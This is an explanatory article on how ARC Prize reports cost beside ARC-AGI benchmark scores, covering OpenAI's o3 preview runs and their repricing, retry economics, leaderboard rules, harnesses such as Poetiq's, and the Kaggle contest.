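# ARC Prize and the reporting of cost and compute beside AI benchmark scores

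## What ARC-AGI tests and why cost belongs beside the score

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). People can solve its puzzles without special training, but for years AI systems mostly could not. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in April 2024, now maintains the tests, runs competitions with prize money and publishes a leaderboard of scores by commercial models. Greg Kamradt is the foundation's president. Individuals, foundations and AI companies fund it, according to its testing policy.

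Since March 2025 the leaderboard has plotted each score against the cost of achieving it. The foundation began asking for cost figures after OpenAI's o3 model reached a record score in December 2024 at a very high price. There are two independent reasons to include cost, one about what intelligence is and the other about fair comparison.

### The puzzles and the test sets

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid, choosing the output's height and width and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. In one task, the test-taker must fill in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. In another, they must extend a diagonal line until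 it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each test input.

The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each follows its own logic, so in principle nobody can prepare for a particular puzzle. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with 407 members of the public. At least two people solved each task that was kept.

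ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private tasks, which the foundation reserves for its competition. Competition entries run without internet access, which excludes commercial models because they run on their makers' servers. In mid-2024 the foundation therefore added 100 "semi-private" tasks for testing these models. It does not publish the tasks, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they may leak a little over time. ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. By September 2026 models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes. The newest generation, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive games.

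Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about a word or less, and companies charge by the token. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer before it answers, which users control through a setting called reasoning effort (low, medium, high and so on). Another way is to draw many samples, meaning complete attempts at the task, and choose among them. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*.

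Scores and costs also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The company Poetiq built a harness that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its solutions. On ARC-AGI-2, this raised accuracy from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The model was the same both times, so each score measures the model and its harness together.

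### Efficiency as part of the definition

Chollet built the benchmark around a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with hand-coded knowledge or with unlimited training data. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the knowledge that went into it carried over to little beyond similar board games. What counts for Chollet is how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

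skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. Priors are whatever the system already contains about the solution when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that neither its starting state nor the simplest fit to its training examples supplies. Of two systems that reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed less help is the more intelligent.

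ARC-AGI-1 turned out to be open to brute-force search, which fits badly with what the test is meant to measure. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the top two programs each searched through chains of hand-written grid operations until they found one that turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs. The runner-up had 50 operations, which allow 125,000 chains of three and more than 300 million chains of five. More computing power therefore lets such a program solve more puzzles without understanding them any better. The winner wrote: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

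Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, counting a task as solved if any team got it, and all of those teams used some form of brute-force search (ARC Prize, 2024). This looks like the basis for the remark in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "basic brute enumeration" could reach up to 50%. The best single brute-force entry was lower, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that the highest they knew of had reached 40%. Still, brute-force search could solve about half the test, and the people using it did not consider it intelligent. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) wrote, "Intelligence is about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively." For that version, the foundation had removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved.

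That sentence goes further than Chollet's 2019 definition, whose formula does not include computation. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but he considered information efficiency the most useful angle for research at the time. The price of a test run is also a poor measure of what the formula does include. A model trained on much of the internet brings vast priors to a puzzle, and the price of its answer does not show how much it relied on them. The definition therefore gives good grounds for distrusting brute force, but measuring efficiency in dollars was a further step, and the foundation itself called cost a starting point.

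Many people do not accept Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, welcomes it as a workable measure but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found ARC systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold, and it interprets this as support for Chollet. The gap shows that accuracy alone can hide a large difference between systems, but whether the more efficient system is more intelligent depends on the definition.

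### Retries and unequal budgets

Reporting cost beside the score also makes comparisons fairer, whatever theory of intelligence one holds. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made this argument about agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, often with tools. Language models answer with some randomness, so a model that fails a task may succeed if asked again.

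Suppose a system solves a certain task on 20% of its tries and can recognise a right answer when it produces one. If it gets up to ten tries, it succeeds about 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is about 11% (0.8^10). It can stop at the first success, so it needs about four and a half tries on average, and the bill rises roughly four and a half times even though the model is no better than before. With ten tries, the system outscores a rival that solves the task on 60% of single tries, but the rival scores higher if it also gets ten.

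The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which overstates the benefit of retrying. A system that scores 20% may solve the same fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case ten tries are no better than one. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that real agents' attempts are correlated. It adds that if a system retries only because the evaluator knows the first answer was wrong, the result needs the label "oracle-assisted", because in real use somebody has to pay for finding the mistake.

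Kapoor and Stroebl's team showed why cost matters by re-running three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debug their code, explore alternatives or "reflect" on failures. The team compared them with simple baselines, one of which called the same model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, but two of the three agents cost over 50% more than this baseline and the third over 50 times more. On a leaderboard that showed only accuracy, the elaborate designs would have looked like progress. The team concluded that evaluations must control for cost even when nobody cares about the money, because retrying raises accuracy but is scientifically meaningless.

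Retries work well in programming because tests can check the code. Where a system cannot check its answers, most of the gain disappears. Suppose the 20% system from before draws ten samples for an ARC puzzle, where it may submit two. If it cannot tell good answers from bad, it submits two at random and succeeds 36% of the time (1 − 0.8^2), and the money spent on the other eight is wasted. The better it chooses, the closer it gets to 89%, the chance that at least one of the ten is right. A common method is a majority vote, which works when the right answer is the most frequent one. When a wrong answer is more frequent, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick it.

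In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps when answers can be checked automatically and when they cannot. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, drawing 250 samples raised the share that one model fixed from 15.9% to 56%. On mathematics word problems, the share for which a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Yet when voting or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, less than one percentage point for a hundred times the computation. Later work has not removed this problem, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns against assuming that majority votes of AI judges converge on the truth.

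ARC puzzles lie between these cases. A system can run a candidate program on the demonstration pairs and discard it if the output is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on the test grid. This partial check is enough for large compute budgets to improve scores. Chollet and colleagues estimated in their 2024 report that one existing method, which had a language model write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, costing millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score now reflects both an approach and its compute budget. This is the stronger of the two arguments for publishing cost because it doesn't depend on how one defines intelligence.

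A given budget also allows more attempts with a cheaper model. In the software-bug experiment, a cheap DeepSeek model given five attempts at each bug fixed 29.62% of them for $10.80 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, given one attempt at each, fixed 24% for $39.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The same Princeton group later ran the kind of evaluation it had asked for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, using a common system that logged every model call and its price. The study included 21,730 rollouts (single runs by one agent at one task) and cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, the team drew a Pareto frontier, a line showing the best accuracy available at each level of spending.

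The more expensive models were often poor value. The most expensive model tested reached the cost-accuracy frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven, at $0.10 per million input tokens compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. A very cheap model can reach the frontier with mediocre accuracy, so this result reflects Gemini's price more than its ability. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

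The harness also affected the cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by two percentage points. Because both the model and the harness differed, this comparison alone doesn't show which accounted for the extra $1,400.

The best-known result is that more reasoning effort often failed to improve accuracy. The team compared lower and higher settings for four models across benchmarks and harnesses, and in 21 of the 36 comparisons the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong, because the 21 include ties. The settings were also modest. For the three Anthropic models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens and the lower setting meant none, while Deep Think used 138,000 tokens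 on a single puzzle. On six of the nine benchmarks, accuracy still tended to rise with the number of tokens used. The finding is good evidence that a higher setting does not guarantee a higher score, but weak evidence about how much the much longer reasoning of 2026 models improves accuracy.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models. Other groups now publish costs routinely. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, began reporting cost, time and tokens per task for every model in its main index. Arena gives a price per task for agents, based on tasks that real users completed, and Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against spending. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at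 a computer's command line, listed 101 agents without enough detail to track the cost of each run.

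## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: one model, two budgets, several prices

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize had already tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1 and presented the results at OpenAI's launch event. The earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

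The test covered both the semi-private and the public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose the two budgets, 6 and 1,024 samples per task. ARC Prize published these figures:

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | n/a |
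| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | n/a |

A sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both semi-private runs, so o3 made many more attempts in the large run rather than longer ones. The system then had to choose an answer, probably by a vote or something similar. The time per task rose only about tenfold, presumably because many samples ran at once.

The public runs do not fit this pattern. Their token counts average about 46,000 per sample in the small run and 23,000 in the large one, and ARC Prize does not explain the difference. The semi-private counts are therefore better for calculating what o3 cost.

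### Why only the small run qualified

The same model had produced two scores 12 points apart on the same tasks, so there was no single "o3 score" to report. ARC Prize wrote that because budgets now varied, efficiency "is now a required metric when reporting performance". It used cost to measure efficiency for the time being and left open which measure would be best.

The public leaderboard already had a spending cap of $10,000. At the prices of the time, the small run cost about $2,000 on the semi-private tasks and $6,677 on the public ones, so it qualified and took first place. The large run was far over the cap. ARC Prize did not price it at first because OpenAI had not yet decided what to charge for o3, and said only that it had used roughly 172 times as much computation as the small run.

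### Three prices for the same tokens

Without an official price, ARC Prize had to borrow one, and it has since changed its choice twice. The first figures work out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which was ten times as high. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Multiplying each rate by the semi-private token counts gives the following costs:

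| Rate per million tokens | Small run, total | Small run, per task | Large run, total | Large run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| $600 (March 2025) | $20,100 | $201 | $3.42 million | $34,200 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

Other published estimates are rounder. A TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana said the estimated cost of the large run had risen from about $3,000 a task to about $30,000. In their paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 a task. The $200 matches the o1-pro rate. The $20,000 is probably a loose rounding, since it would need a rate of about $350 per million tokens, which matches none of the three rates.

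The stated reason for the March increase is open to question. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute. But o3's token counts already included all of its samples, which is why they rose in proportion to the number of samples. If o1-pro's high price per token covered extra computation behind each visible answer, then applying that price to all of o3's tokens charged for some of that computation twice. OpenAI has not published enough about either system to determine whether this happened.

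The increase also put even the small semi-private run over the spending cap. At $600 per million tokens it cost $20,100, about twice the $10,000 limit. ARC Prize removed the large run from its chart but kept the small one, labelled as a preview. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, read the limit as $10,000 per task, which would explain why the small run stayed. But the 2024 write-up had applied the limit to a whole run, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still restrict it to systems "which required less than $10,000 to run". At $80 per million the small run is back under the cap, so its eligibility depended on the price of a different product.

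The table in the write-up now mixes two of the rates. ARC Prize repriced three of the four runs at $80 per million tokens, but the small public run is still listed at $66,772, which is ten times the original $6,677 apart from rounding. At $80 it would be about $8,900, or $22 a task instead of $167. A public task in the small run therefore appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens.

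### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without that data, so it could not say how much the data had helped.

Later accounts describe the training data differently. Ord wrote that it was 75% of the public *test* set, and ARC Prize wrote in April 2025 that it was 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. If the training data included public evaluation tasks, o3 had already seen some of the questions behind its two public scores. Those scores were higher than the semi-private ones, but Chollet and colleagues note that the public evaluation set has generally been easier than the private one, so the gap is not evidence of leakage.

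The semi-private scores are less open to this objection because those tasks were unpublished. Training on a public training set is also ordinary practice, and the foundation describes the ARC-AGI-2 training set as intended for that purpose. The objection is stronger when people compare o3 with its predecessor, o1, which had no such tuning, because some unknown part of the improvement comes from practice with the format and common puzzle ideas. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that practice counts as experience, so the result earns less credit.

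### Ord's critique and Chollet's defence

Ord made a broader criticism in a January 2025 essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. OpenAI's models had never run at the same cost per task. The small o3 run used more than ten times as much computation as o1 at its low setting, and the large run used more than a thousand times as much. The chart's logarithmic cost axis, on which each step multiplies the cost by ten, made o3's costs look much closer to o1's than they were. Because the budgets did not overlap, nobody could tell how much of the higher score came from a better model and how much from spending more.

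Ord also noted that brute force typically produces steady gains for exponentially rising costs. The repeated-sampling experiments by Brown and colleagues gave curves of this shape, and so did OpenAI's charts for o1. Ord did not conclude that OpenAI's models were brute force. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but saw little in the published data to show how much better.

In April 2025, after the price increase, Ord (2025) described the large run again in more concrete terms. For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 attempts of about 137 pages each. That is about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. This comparison is based on the number of tokens, so it does not depend on what OpenAI charges.

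Another of Ord's points from April, about whether o3 was a real advance, does depend on the price. In January, o3 had seemed to do better than the o1 models' trend of score against cost. On the revised chart it was barely above that trend, and Ord thought the training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. But o3 had moved on the chart only because ARC Prize had multiplied its price by ten, and that price was provisional, so the argument should not have depended on it. At the current rate the small run costs $27 a task, close to the original $20, which restores most of the lead Ord saw in January.

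Chollet, who wrote the foundation's analysis, denied that the result came from "applying brute force compute to the benchmark". He cited the record of OpenAI's GPT series, which had gone from 0% to 5% in four years of enormous growth, and said no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. He suggested that o3 assembles a new method for each puzzle by searching through possible chains of thought (written-out lines of reasoning), probably with a second model judging which are promising. He called this speculation, and OpenAI had not described how the system worked.

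A comparison with GPT-4o partly supports Chollet. In an earlier post about o1, ARC Prize described how the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task, tested them on the demonstration pairs and scored 43%. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task. The comparison is imperfect because a single o3 sample runs to 56,000 tokens and may include much trial and error, and because o3 had trained on ARC puzzles. Still, repeated sampling alone seems unlikely to explain o3's score in the small run.

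The large run drew 170 times as many samples as the small run, all of the same kind, and scored 11.8 points higher, or about five points for each tenfold increase in computation. At the current rate, each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000. This part of the result looks much like the repeated sampling that Ord had in mind, although gains also get harder near the top of any test.

### The o3 that customers could buy

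OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored much lower, with 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which counted as wrong. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9% and 2.9%, respectively, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5% on that test as mostly noise.

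The two "o3 low" scores, 76% and 41%, come from different models run in different ways. "Low" meant six samples per task for the December preview, a setting separate from reasoning effort, while for the released model it referred to reasoning effort itself.

At high effort, the released model often timed out. It answered only 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing tasks tended to be harder. By June, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed o3 at high effort at 60.8%, about 21 points below the partial result. The smaller o4-mini model fell about 30 points, from 89% on the 29 tasks it had answered to 58.7%.

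The missing ARC training is only one of several changes that could account for part of the drop from 75.7% to 53%. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, could handle images, was tuned for chat and products, and did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute. The released model had not trained directly on ARC tasks, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely, since the public tasks are widely available online.

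The December scores were a poor guide for anyone choosing a product, because no customer could buy the system, outsiders could not rerun the test, and the system's cost was estimated from the price of a different model. OpenAI's o3-pro did not match the preview's scores either. In June it scored 59.3% at $4.16 a task, slightly below the ordinary o3 at high effort, which cost $0.50 a task. Ord, who put o1 at 30.7%, estimated that the released o3 at medium effort had delivered about half of the preview's gain over o1, and he was impressed by how much less it cost.

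The preview turned out to be a much better sign of what was technically possible, since OpenAI was selling a model with a higher score within a year.

### How far the price has fallen

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a task. ARC Prize compared this with about $4,500 a task for the large o3 run and announced a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). It had repriced o3 at $80 per million tokens only a day earlier. The same comparison would have given an improvement of about 2,900 times at the o1-pro rate and about 290 times at the original rate.

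The choice of baseline matters even more than the rate. The large run was a very expensive way to use o3, and the small run reached 75.7% for $27 a task. Compared with the small run, GPT-5.2 Pro cost slightly less than half as much per task and scored about 15 points higher.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the 390-fold fall in cost largely to fewer parallel samples rather than better algorithms, but that is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, so its $11.64 per task pays for at most about 69,000 tokens, not much more than a single o3 sample. When OpenAI cut o3 from 1,024 samples to six, the score dropped by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro used fewer billed tokens than those six samples and still outscored the 1,024-sample run. Unless it does a great deal of unbilled computation, the model itself must have improved, through either better reasoning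 or more training on puzzles of this kind. The survey says it cannot distinguish between the two.

Prices kept falling. By February 2026, according to the survey, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% at $1.88 a task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had reached 84.7% at $0.17. Gemini 3 Flash scored nine points higher than the small o3 run at less than a hundredth of the price.

Ord's January 2025 essay assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a score like the large run's would take roughly five years to fall to about $3, Ord's figure for what a person is paid. Opus 4.6 reached that price in little more than a year. People who had told Ord that the price would soon fall were right, although ARC Prize's estimate first rose tenfold.

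A score that set a record in December 2024 is now unremarkable. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores without prices, gives Thinking Machines' Inkling model 79.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. That was higher than the small o3 run's score but the second-lowest of the ten entries for that month. By November, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%.

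## The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard rules and what a dollar figure measures

When ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, ARC Prize announced that it would publish an efficiency figure with every ARC-AGI score from then on. It started with cost "because it is the most directly comparable between human and AI performance". The first scores were:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
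| Human panel (at least two people solved the task) | 98% | 100% | $17 |
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3 preview, small run | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0% | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% | $0.29 |

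The AI systems differed much more in cost than in their ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were all in the range that Chollet and colleagues treat as mostly noise. The o3 preview and the ARChitects' program scored one point apart, but the o3 preview cost 800 times as much. That ratio was based on the o1-pro price, which ARC Prize later stopped using. At the current rate, the o3 preview still cost about 100 times as much.

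The leaderboard plots score against cost per task, with a line joining the points for one model at different effort levels. ARC Prize notes that the lines typically flatten, so each increase in effort adds less to the score than the last. To compare two models, a reader can pick a cost and see which line is higher there, or pick a score and see which model reaches it at lower cost. If the lines cross, the better model depends on the budget. If they cover different ranges of cost, as o1 and o3 did in Ord's complaint, a reader cannot tell from the chart whether a higher score reflects a better model or more spending.

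### What the testing rules prevent

Under its testing policy as of November 2026, ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail prices, usually per million tokens, and ignores what a company pays to run its own model. Companies therefore cannot supply flattering internal figures, and anyone can check the calculation. But a company can still change its model's position on the chart by changing the price. For an unreleased model, ARC Prize uses another model's price, as it did for o3. If the maker of an open model doesn't sell access to it, ARC Prize uses another provider and calculates the cost from that provider's price.

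The $10,000 spending cap dates from June 2024, before o3, when ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* combined it with a refund of up to $2,500 for reproducing a record score. The post explained that the gap between the two amounts would encourage people to write efficient code. On the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the cap works out to $83 a task. That rules out anything like o3's large run and protects the budget of a small nonprofit. But because the cap is in dollars, it allows more computation whenever computing prices fall. ARC Prize later exceeded the cap in its own tests on ARC-AGI-3.

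Each published score comes from a single run, which prevents anyone from repeating the test and keeping the best result but makes the scores noisier. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 120 tasks, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Real models vary less because they reliably solve some tasks and fail others, but a lead of two or three points may still be luck. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise, but it would cost several times as much and expose the hidden tasks more.

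ARC Prize often tests a model at several effort levels and reports each one separately, so that a company cannot quote the score from its highest setting beside the cost of its lowest. Companies name the levels themselves, so "high" at one company may mean far more computation than "high" at another. Testing several levels also weakens the single-run rule, because anyone who quotes only the best of six levels is choosing the highest of six noisy results. Timeouts sometimes prevent a full run at the highest levels, and ARC Prize then says which level it left out and why.

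Models get no tools on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 unless the published test configuration declares them. They receive the puzzle and return a grid, without running code or searching the web. This makes comparisons between models fairer, and the ban on web search also keeps the hidden tasks off the internet. But the rule covers only ARC Prize's own software. A company can build repeated attempts or self-checking into its service, and outsiders would see one model giving one answer. Chollet and colleagues expect general-purpose harnesses to move "behind the API" in this way, which would make it harder to say what a score for "the model" covers.

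For commercial interfaces, the policy requires gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that is good at many things, and has less to gain from one that is good only at ARC puzzles. The threshold excludes young companies however good their models are, and it does not stop large ones from training on ARC data. ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the correct ARC colour codes, matching green to 3 and magenta to 6, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC data. It believes such exposure is helping models on both grid benchmarks, but cannot tell how much, or whether the companies intend it.

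Everyone else can submit to the ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists scores and costs after a light review. Most entries are unverified, and their scores can come from public tasks. A "verified" score comes from a test that ARC Prize ran on hidden tasks. ARC Prize may verify an exceptional community entry if all its code is open and it runs within 12 hours. For ARC-AGI-2, the public and semi-private scores must then agree to within three percentage points, to guard against systems that have learned the public tasks.

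Three points is a tight limit for sets of 120 tasks. If the two sets are random draws from one pool, a legitimate system that solves about half of each would exceed the limit more often than not. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which should narrow the gap, but a legitimate entry could still fail by chance.

### What Poetiq's extra $30 bought

Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro, which ARC Prize verified in late 2025, shows what the cost column adds. The harness is a refinement loop. Such a loop proposes a solution, checks it, and uses what went wrong to produce a better one. ARC Prize lists it in a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", which tracks improvements that added software brings to commercial models. These were the main ARC-AGI-2 results at the time:

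| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |

The Deep Think figures and Poetiq's exact cost come from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize rounds that cost to $30 or $31.

Poetiq's system scored higher than Deep Think at less than half the cost. Both use Gemini 3 models, and ARC Prize's notes mention provisional costs based on Gemini 3 Pro's price, probably for Deep Think. If so, the same price applied to both, and the difference in dollars roughly reflects a difference in tokens.

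The comparison with plain Gemini 3 Pro is less clear-cut. Poetiq's harness solved about 28 more of the 120 tasks but raised the cost of the whole set from about $97 to about $3,700, or around $130 for each additional task solved. That might be worth paying for a very valuable problem but not for thousands of routine ones, for which Opus 4.5 offered a smaller improvement over plain Gemini 3 Pro at only $1.39 more per task. A ranking by score alone would have put Poetiq first without showing this tradeoff.

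Deep Think also shows that staying under the spending cap depends on prices. Its full run cost about $9,260, so an 8% higher price would have put it over the limit, even with the same model and answers.

The cost of refinement soon fell. Poetiq reported 75% for under $8 a task with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 25 December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That result was on the public tasks, so it shouldn't be ranked with the verified 54%. Poetiq also said that the model's "X-High" effort setting was probably cheaper per task than "High" because it reached correct answers sooner. More effort per attempt can lower the total cost when the refinement loop stops at the first success.

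### The offline contest

The ARC Prize contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and has different rules from the leaderboard. Programs run offline on Kaggle's machines, and teams must publish their code to win a prize. In 2025, each submission got about $50 worth of computing, and teams could not buy more during the test. Companies' prices did not affect the result.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks, at a cost ARC Prize lists as $0.20 per task. That was seven points below Gemini 3 Pro at a quarter of the price, though the two costs are not directly comparable. ARC Prize lists the same $0.20 for all five winning teams, even though their methods varied, and the figure is about what $50 divided by the 240 semi-private and private tasks gives. It is therefore probably the budget per task, and some of the programs may have used less.

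Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 a task, and calls it over 5,000 times cheaper than the top 2025 entries. If the $0.20 is a budget, that ratio compares what the solver spent with what the other teams were allowed to spend. The solver is still very cheap, since it finished all 240 hidden tasks on the contest hardware in under five minutes.

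A year later the contest scores were far higher. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that, in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also describes the test as offline, with hidden tasks.

Faisal gives no cost per task for Chen's system. The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* again ban internet access, but leave the hardware limits to be announced at launch. In June 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard notes still gave the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks. If $50 was the limit for the final test, Chen's system cost at most about $0.42 a task to run, or $0.21 if the budget covered 240 tasks.

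Even without an exact cost, the rise from 24% to 91% is strong evidence of progress, because both winning entries had to run offline on limited hardware. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while high efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had passed 85% under the contest's limits, so either the ideas came quickly or engineering went further than ARC Prize expected.

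### Retail prices and training costs

A retail price combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the company's chips and the profit it hopes to make. Poetiq reported that its loop reached about the same accuracy with Opus 4.5 as with Gemini 3 Pro, but that Opus cost about $60 a task, twice as much. The dollar figures do not show whether Opus needed more tokens or Anthropic charged more for each one. The difference may not matter to a customer, who pays the same either way, but a researcher comparing how efficiently the models reason also needs the token counts.

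Prices also change over time, as o3's did. A fall in cost per task can come from a better model, better chips or a price war, so a chart of falling costs shows what customers pay more reliably than it shows progress in algorithms.

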